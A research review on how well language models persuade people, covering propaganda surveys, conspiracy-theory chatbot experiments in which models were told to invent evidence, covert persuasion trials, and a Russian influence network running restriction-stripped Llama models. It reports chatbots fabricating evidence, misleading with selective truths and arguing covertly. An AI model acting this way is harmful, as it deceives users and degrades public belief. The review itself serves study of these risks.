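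These are good reasons to expect newer models to compare better with human propagandists, but Stafford's doubts about whether either kind of propaganda changes lasting beliefs remain. The survey's weaknesses affected both kinds of article about equally, so its comparison between them is much more trustworthy than its estimate of how far they move public opinion. GPT-3 could write this sort of article nearly as well as professional propagandists. Stafford also accepts this, but doubts that the work of writing poor-quality text was ever what limited propaganda, and expects more harm from false identities and communities.

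### Better-known issues

Later experiments tested one-way messages on issues that Americans regularly argue about. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three of them, which Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 participants. Participants said how much they supported a policy, such as a carbon tax, paid parental leave or a ban on assault weapons, then read a short message and answered again. The control group read a neutral text on another subject, so the researchers could separate the effect of the argument from the effect of reading something and answering twice.

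Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 changed attitudes significantly more than the neutral text, even on the polarised issues. They were about as effective as messages by ordinary people, which is consistent with the negligible average difference in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis. Obscure topics may have inflated Goldstein's figures, but generated messages can also persuade people on familiar topics.

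Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much messages written by language models change people's opinions. In April and May 2024, they surveyed 25,982 American adults on ten policy issues, including immigration and healthcare. Participants either read a message of about 150 to 250 words, written by a person or one of 24 language models, or gave their opinion without reading anything. Messages from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points towards the position they supported.

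This is less than a third of Goldstein's figure, but Goldstein counted how many more people agreed with a claim, whereas Hackenburg averaged how far everyone's views moved. The familiarity of the issues probably matters too. The effect in Hackenburg's study varied considerably between issues and was larger for veterans' healthcare than for affirmative action. Earlier research has found that people are easier to persuade on subjects that get less attention.

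### Do larger models persuade more?

The 24 models ranged from about 70 million parameters to the leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The effect then rose with the logarithm of a model's size:

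difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Doubling the number of parameters therefore adds about 0.9 percentage points, and a tenfold increase adds 2.9, whether from 7 to 70 billion parameters or from 70 to 700 billion.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models at most a tenth of their size. The formula alone does not quite support this, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. Direct comparisons support it better, because Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed to be more than 40 times as large. No model significantly outperformed the human-written messages.

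The smallest models were probably less persuasive because they failed at the basic task. The researchers gave each model a score of up to 3 for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models with a score of 2 or less hardly persuaded anyone. Once the analysis took this score into account, size no longer made a statistically significant difference. Emotional language, moral language, message length and readability did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, but it agrees with Goldstein's results, where removing two articles that missed the point closed most of the gap.

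The leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores on the basic task, so making them larger could not improve their messages in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues expected the effect of short, one-way messages to level off soon, at about 12 points. A cheap model may therefore be good enough for a propagandist, and restricting access to the largest models would not prevent this use.

The limit on persuasiveness depends on how developers train the models, however, and nobody had trained these models specifically to persuade. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites evidence that some kinds of post-training let a smaller open model match or outperform a much larger one. Newer models also seem more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four models from 2025 shifted opinions on immigration and the minimum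 wage more than real campaign advertisements did. Earlier research had found no clear difference between older models and advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest. These models differ from older ones in post-training as well as size, so the result is compatible with Hackenburg's finding that size alone adds little persuasiveness.

Campaign advertisements are a low standard for comparison, and all these studies measured opinions in surveys. Evidence from everyday life is harder to collect and less dramatic. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion by AI barely changed people's politics over two months, far longer than the minute or two it takes to read an article in a survey.

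## Chatbots instructed to argue for conspiracy theories

Unlike a propaganda article, a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether a chatbot can talk people into false beliefs as easily as out of them. Across the experiments, 3,996 American adults each discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it.

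The researchers define a conspiracy theory as a claim that two or more people secretly worked together to bring about something of public interest. A few such claims turn out to be true, but when a model with web search checked the theories participants named, it rated 91% as false and 2% as true.

### Undecided participants

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people with a rating between 25 and 75 took part. Undecided people could move in either direction, and a comparison between convinced believers and sceptics would have been hard to interpret because the two groups differ in many ways. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who firmly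 believe or reject a theory.

The conversation began with the participant's own description. Participants could send up to ten messages and typically sent four or five, over five or six minutes in the first three experiments. They then rated the theory again.

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically different. Study 2 had similar results with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o: belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to, as often as the version without safeguards.

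In both studies, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. One participant in Study 2 suspected that the government was controlling people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and backed it with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99.

The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, because earlier research had found that such conversations hardly change belief. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in Study 1 does not depend on this assumption, but the finding that the model raised and lowered belief by similar amounts does. If ratings would have risen by two points anyway, the model's effects would be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall of 14.1.

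The averages also don't show how individual responses differed. Belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but rose by that much for only 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The model made many people slightly more inclined to believe a theory and persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon one.

Participants did not think less of the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as slightly stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the model that argued against the theory), said that it told them more that was new, and considered it about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. One likely reason is that they had chosen theories they already half believed, so the model was partly agreeing with them. (A pooled analysis of all four studies reports higher ratings for the model that argued against the theory.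 This contradicts the separate results of the first two studies, and the paper does not explain it.)

### Accurate claims only

In Study 3, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer let the chatbot invent evidence. They told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. To check whether it did, they had another language model look up its claims on the web and score them from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

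| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories and hardly affected the case against them. GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

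For the average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85%. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 came from less convincing arguments and the rest from conversations in which the model changed sides. Costello and colleagues give more weight to the changes of side. Either way, the drop probably occurred because false theories have less true evidence in their favour.

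A propagandist would leave out an instruction to be factual. A company that builds a chatbot could include one, but users might get around it. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda articles. Their detection software classified 99% of the results as propaganda. Fine-tuning worked better and significantly reduced the propaganda that the open model Llama 3.1 wrote on request.

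### Misleading with true statements

Belief still rose by 4.6 points when GPT-4o had to be accurate. A speaker can support a false conclusion with carefully chosen true statements, a practice known as paltering.

Suppose someone wants people to think that the owner of a burnt warehouse started the fire. They could point out that the owner had increased the insurance in March, the sprinklers were off that night, and the owner was abroad. All three statements are true, but they leave out that the insurer had required every business on the estate to increase its cover, that the sprinklers were off for a scheduled repair, and that investigators traced the fire to a faulty battery charger. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would find no errors.

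Costello and colleagues think that GPT-4o did something similar by emphasising suggestive facts and omitting context. In the quarter of conversations in each study with the most accurate claims, belief still rose where the model promoted the theory, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. This supports their view but does not prove it, because the studies did not randomly assign accuracy. Theories with more true evidence in their favour may be easier to argue for both accurately and persuasively.

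True statements did not account for all of the remaining effect either. GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims per conversation in Study 3. If 5.9% were false, and these were spread randomly across conversations, about half the conversations contained at least one false claim.

David Rand, one of the researchers, made the same point about political persuasion in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), warning that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Any safeguard that only checks claims separately can miss paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. It would also have to judge whether the conclusion follows and what is missing.

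### Four newer models

For Study 4, Costello and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI that were among the most advanced at the time. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one of these models. The models had their developers' default safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

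| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief more than GPT-4o had. These newer models also wrote roughly 2,600 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard GPT-4o, which may partly explain the difference. When told to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

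GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. It was no less advanced than the other models, so a developer can evidently train a capable model to resist such instructions. The other models' results show that developers do not routinely do this. GPT-5.2 still tried to promote the theory in about one in five of these conversations.

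Of the three models that followed the instructions, Claude made the fewest false claims but had the largest effect. The ranking is uncertain because only about 160 people talked to each model under each instruction, but a model can apparently be persuasive without constantly making false claims.

Across all four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, in whichever direction the model argued, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political identity made no reliable difference. The effect also varied by theory. Belief that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job differed by 38.7 points depending on which side the model took, compared with 18.3 points for belief in a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base that features in many stories about aliens.

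### Corrections and social media posts

To correct any false beliefs, the researchers told participants whose model had promoted a theory, after their second rating, that it might have used made-up information. These participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails finished with a belief rating of 10.

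These corrections came within minutes, just after the person had learned that the first model might have deceived them, and covered exactly the claims the person had heard. Corrections elsewhere rarely have these advantages. Someone who hears the same claims from a chatbot at home may never find out that it had instructions to mislead.

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posting was hypothetical because Costello and colleagues did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Among participants who heard arguments against the theory, the share who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

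Arguments for the theory had a much weaker effect than arguments against it. The share of people who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 percentage points after a conversation with Claude, 8.5 after Grok and 4.1 after Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. After a conversation with GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points. Even in conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguments against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguments for it.

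One explanation is that people risk their reputation when they post something false. A person may privately find a theory more plausible and still not want to be publicly associated with it. If people's real posts match the imaginary ones, this would limit how far a theory spreads through those a chatbot has persuaded, but an influence operation could still post through its own accounts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

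Costello and colleagues kept most features of the conversation fixed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied many of them to find out which ones matter. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could have left after two turns for the same fee.

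Conversations changed opinions more than single messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, close to the 5.8 points in the same team's earlier study of single messages. A conversation with the model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more than that.

The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to its effect.

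| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| The post-training of GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that selects the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

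The second model had learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on 9,000 successful conversations brought no significant gain.

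Giving the models personal information about the listener increased persuasion less than the publicity around targeted political advertising might suggest. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

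Overall, a model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, scoring them above 50 out of 100. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. It therefore made at least twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the study.

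The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. One model did not become significantly more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

This seems at odds with Costello's results, where banning false claims greatly reduced the model's effect. The topics probably explain the difference. A chatbot arguing for or against a tax can find plenty of true statements on either side, so it gains little by inventing false ones, but true evidence that the moon landing was fake is much harder to find.

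### Chatbots and human persuaders

Neither Costello's study nor the British one compared the models with people. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues covered 7 studies that did, and found almost no difference between models and people (g = 0.02). Here, g is the difference between the average results for models and people, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

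The average combines very different experiments. Of the 12 comparisons in the 7 studies, 7 used single messages and only 5 used conversations. The studies included Goldstein's test of GPT-3's propaganda, Chu and Liu's test of ChatGPT's stories and the Stanford test of policy messages. Some comparisons measured attitudes, one measured how often people followed advice in a quiz, and others measured only how effective a message seemed. About three quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of 0.02 may not describe any particular use of a model well.

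Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences by analysing the model, the format and the topic together. Compared with people, models did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The models were also old. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The most recent model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

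Newer models are more persuasive than people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 against several groups of people. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

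The models' advantage came largely from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This result agrees with the earlier finding about the number of claims and helps explain why the meta-analysis found so little difference between single messages of equal length.

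*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), a newer study, also found only a small gap between people and GPT-4.5. Both wrote charity appeals of up to 280 characters. Readers, who had ten cents to give away or keep, gave slightly more in response to the model's appeals.

It is harder to say which of the newer models is the most persuasive. On immigration, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports effects of 0.193 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.120 for Grok 4, with standard errors of 0.121 and 0.071, so Claude's lead could easily be due to chance.

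### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Participants in these experiments had signed up for a paid survey and discussed a topic the researchers chose. Few people at home would spend ten minutes debating policy with a chatbot. People also notice when a chatbot keeps bringing up politics by itself, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

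*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an attempt to measure AI persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it in the summer of 2026. After four weeks of getting used to it, some unknowingly received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, for example on jobs or personal finances.

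Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a typical survey experiment. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In terms of a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

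The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of those with the biased chatbot had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still never encountered it. Passing remarks also evidently persuade much less than a sustained argument, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

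The same obstacle may not apply to conspiracy theories. People who half believe one may well ask a chatbot about it, so the chatbot would not have to steer the conversation to it. The field experiment did not test this. The researchers also paid participants and tested only one policy, which they chose partly because few Americans hold firm views on it.

Some effects of persuasion last a month or more. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Caffier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Costello in which conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the reduction lasted two months. Costello's 2026 experiments did not measure how long a belief in a conspiracy theory lasts after a chatbot has encouraged it, because the researchers corrected every such belief within minutes. The experiments also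 did not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra, and because GPT-5.2 behaved differently from its rivals, one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

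## A Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted AI

Outside an experiment, a propaganda site has to attract its own readers. In September 2023, one such site, DCWeekly.org, switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI. Researchers have a nearly complete record of what it published before and after the switch.

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like a conservative news site from Washington, belonged to a pro-Kremlin influence operation. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes the site's professional layout, invented history as a weekly paper and 17 journalists, none of whom seemed genuine. The photograph of its senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", showed the author Judy Batalion. Technical records connected the site to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police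 officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan has consistently denied working with the Russian government, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025).

The site helped spread invented stories, and Linvill and Warren list 12 of them from the end of August 2023 onwards. In one, a woman claimed in a video that she had worked at the jeweller Cartier in New York and that the wife of Ukraine's president had spent $1.1 million there. The woman lived in Saint Petersburg. African news sites published the story first, DC Weekly followed a day later, and Russian media then cited the Nigerian version. Researchers call this narrative laundering, because each retelling makes the origin harder to see.

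To look like a real newspaper, DC Weekly needed a steady supply of ordinary news in addition to the twelve stories. It had published over 40,000 articles by mid-November 2023, and its operators used AI mainly for the ordinary news.

### From copying to rewriting

Before it adopted AI, DC Weekly copied most of its articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site. Software replaced the source's name with "DC Weekly", so several articles introduced The Gateway Pundit's founder as "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft".

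Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, studied the change in *Generative propaganda* (2025). They had downloaded the site's posts before the public exposure, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They dated the switch to 20 September. Before then, they could find every article word for word on another site. Afterwards, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, but many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a report that Fox News or another outlet had published that day.

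Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of articles also contained notes in which the model described its instructions. These notes show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone, favourable treatment of Republicans and criticism of American support for Ukraine. The operators also had AI score Fox News articles for importance, probably to help choose which to rewrite. On the first day, the model took the cynical tone too far and turned a weather report about Hurricane Lee into an attack on Fox for profiting from fear and misery. Another article, however, ended with a note that it was neutral and did not follow the "biased preferences" in the instructions.

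The evidence about which model the operators used is weaker. A note in an article from the first day attributes the text to OpenAI's GPT-3, and Wack and colleagues accept this. But a model can output the wrong name for itself, and OpenAI already offered newer models by then, so the note is better evidence that the operators used an OpenAI model than that they used GPT-3 specifically.

Linvill and Warren found signs that the site had used AI for translation in the earlier period too, as early as May 2023. The study therefore compares copying with large-scale rewriting, rather than no AI use with AI use.

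### More articles a day

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues measured this increase against an earlier, busier period because the site had slowed down sharply in the two months before the switch. Linvill and Warren put the site's earlier output at about 400 articles a week, or 57 a day, and 2.4 times that would be about 137 a day.

The researchers also used a regression discontinuity analysis, which compares the trends in weekly output on either side of 20 September and tests for a jump at that date. The jump was statistically significant. However, this method shows that AI caused the jump only if nothing else affecting output changed at the same time. Output was unusually low just before the switch, so some of the jump may have been a recovery.

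Other things also changed. The first of the 12 invented stories appeared on 31 August and the second on 20 September itself, so the operators had a new reason to make the site look busy. They may also have had more money or staff. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out such internal changes.

If AI increased the site's output, the most likely reason is that it gave the operators more articles to choose from. Speed wouldn't explain an increase, since software can copy articles faster than a model can rewrite them. But a site that only copies needs sources that already have the right slant, and few do. With a model, the operators could take an ordinary Fox News report, add the slant and hide the source. This fits the change in sources, though nobody outside the operation knows what it cost or how many people worked on it.

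### A wider range of topics

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur together. It treats each group as a topic and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They used 28 topics for each period and calculated every article's entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

where p₁ is the share of the first topic in the article, and so on. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, an article with 92% on one topic and 8% on another has an entropy of 0.28, and a split of 83% and 17% gives 0.46. The average for DC Weekly rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It also rose with every other number of topics that the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

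Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a more diverse range of topics, but their average measures how mixed the topics are within individual articles. A newspaper with one article purely about football and another purely about tax would score 0. The slant itself could have raised DC Weekly's score, because dozens of its articles on the war between Israel and Hamas contained irrelevant remarks about "big corporations" and "pharma".

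A second test used a language model to score how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. It fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which could explain some of these changes, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

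These scores show that the mix of topics changed, but not that it became wider. The best evidence for a wider range is that the site had relied on a few highly partisan sources and now also used mainstream news. Wack and colleagues note that the change in topics may have been an unintended effect of adopting AI.

### The survey of readers

To test whether rewriting thousands of articles by machine had made them less convincing, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, recruited online and balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. Each participant saw articles from only one period. The analysis included 880 of the 892 participants, excluding eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check.

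Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5, a measure largely taken from Goldstein and colleagues' survey on propaganda written by GPT-3. They also rated the website's credibility. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513).

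These figures imply a standard error of about 0.018, so a true difference in credibility of more than about 0.05 is unlikely for these articles, although a nonsignificant result does not prove that there is no difference. This limit is less certain for the rest of the site, because the survey covered only 20 of the 22,889 articles.

The older articles were copies of ones that people had written for other outlets, not the work of DC Weekly's own propagandists. The survey therefore shows that AI rewrites, mostly of reports from Fox News and Russian state media, were about as convincing as the partisan journalism that the site used to steal. This would help a propagandist who wants to publish more articles without lowering their quality, but it gives no reason to think that AI made any single article more persuasive.

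The survey also did not test how convincing the site was as a whole, because participants rated single articles. Someone who followed a link to the Cartier story might have looked around, found a hundred new articles and concluded that the site was genuine.

### Output and reach

An operation's output is the amount it publishes, and its reach is the number of people who see it. Its effect on beliefs depends on both, and on how much the text changes the people who read it:

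people persuaded = articles × readers per article × share of readers persuaded

The table applies this to an imaginary site that persuades 2% of its readers. For simplicity, nobody reads more than one article.

| Situation | Articles a day | Readers per article | People persuaded a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| More articles, each with as many readers as before | 120 | 100 | 240 |
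| More articles, but the same number of readers in total | 120 | about 42 | 100 |
| A single article that spreads widely | 1 | 20,000 | 400 |

Output is 2.4 times as high in both the second and third rows, but in the third row the extra articles persuade no additional people, because they only spread the same readers over more pages. Wack and colleagues measured output and used a survey to study the effect on each reader, but they had no readership figures for the site. Their study therefore cannot show which of these rows is closest to what happened at DC Weekly.

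The 12 invented stories varied widely in reach. Linvill and Warren counted at least 40,000 English-language social media posts about a claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought him two yachts for $75 million. They counted about 35 for a story about a murderer's supposed past in a Ukrainian regiment. AI-written background articles surrounded both stories, so those articles alone cannot explain why one spread.

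JD Vance, then a senator and now the US vice president, repeated the yacht claim when explaining his opposition to further support for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Even in this case, DC Weekly's role is unclear, because a post about the yachts with 4.2 million views credited a different site, The Islander, and DC Weekly had no social media accounts. Linvill and Warren concluded that it was impossible to measure DC Weekly's contribution to each story with confidence.

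### Hundreds of new sites

The operation continued after DC Weekly was exposed. Microsoft later named it Storm-1516, as EDMO's *Storm-1516 the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* explains. The security company Recorded Future uses the name CopyCop for the network of websites that Dougan allegedly runs. The network publishes material for Storm-1516 and other operations.

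The network's output grew quickly, to over 19,000 articles a month by spring 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. After Recorded Future described the network on 9 May 2024, the operators registered nearly all of 120 new sites within three days and created more than 1,000 fake journalists for them.

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that by early June the AI-generated articles had received "little to no amplification" on social media, except for those on one new French site, which had also begun to publish material probably written by people. The new sites lacked the software that the older ones had probably used to count visitors, so the operators may have had only a rough idea of how many people read them.

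The network added at least 300 more sites in 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Of 35 new sites for American readers, only six had carried an invented story or received a mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. The operators may have been saving them for later, since they often leave a site in this state until they need it for an invented story.

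### Models on the network's own computers

By 2025, the operators had probably stopped relying on commercial AI services. Recorded Future thinks they run versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models that other developers have modified to remove restrictions. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In a later television interview, his screen showed a program that used Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer. The US Treasury and The Washington Post have reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the servers.

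The exact model is less certain. A leaked note in one article put the model's knowledge cutoff at January 2023, but the closest match Recorded Future found has a cutoff of March 2023. The cutoff date a model gives for itself is often slightly wrong.

By running a model themselves, the operators avoid a provider's refusals. No AI company can notice their activity and close their account, as happened to other operations in 2026. The models they probably use are small, with 8 billion parameters, but Hackenburg's 2024 experiment suggests that size matters little for short political messages.

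The modified models seem to make embarrassing mistakes. Recorded Future suggests removing a model's restrictions can also make it worse at following instructions. In June 2025, an "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Other articles included the model's requests for clearer instructions. The operators apparently published these articles without reading them, which keeps their costs down.

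### Millions of views in 2026

The network's invented stories seem to reach far more people than its background articles. Meduza, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 190 such stories since August 2023, with twice as many in early 2026 as in the same months of 2025. They spread mainly through X, where one account with over 630,000 followers posted almost 60 of them. In February 2026, a false claim linking French President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein appeared in 38,000 posts on X with 20.4 million views, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

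The most detailed figures concern Armenia, which held parliamentary elections in June 2026. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 15 of the network's campaigns there. The campaigns' 475 posts on X had 149.5 million views but 175,781 interactions, such as likes and reposts, about one for every 850 views. A view means that X displayed the post, whether or not anyone read or believed it. About 91% of the posts were in English, and only two campaigns used Armenian, so most of these views probably did not come from Armenian voters.

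DFRLab judges with moderate confidence that some of the accounts promoting the posts were paid, and at least seven belonged to a group of marketing accounts that had promoted the network's stories before Hungary's election. A large following does not guarantee readers for a website, however. The same accounts promoted REST Media, a separate pro-Russian site, but most of its articles had fewer than a thousand views, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*.

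Language models probably still help produce some articles. On three sites aimed at Armenia, DFRLab found fluent Armenian articles with stray Russian words, including Russian stems with correct Armenian endings. This suggests automatic translation from Russian, though DFRLab could not confirm the cause.

But the network now relies less on sites full of generated articles. More than half of the stories about Armenia first appeared in established Turkish outlets, which, unlike DC Weekly, already had real readers. Accounts on X then cited the stories as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no evidence that these outlets shared an operator, and did not establish that they knowingly took part.

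## Influence operations exposed by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Researchers had to work out DC Weekly's use of AI from the articles it published. OpenAI and Anthropic can see the instructions that people running influence operations type into the companies' chatbots. In reports from August, September and October 2026, the companies describe people using AI to plan campaigns, write to their superiors and invent authors, as well as to write propaganda.

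### The Breakout Scale

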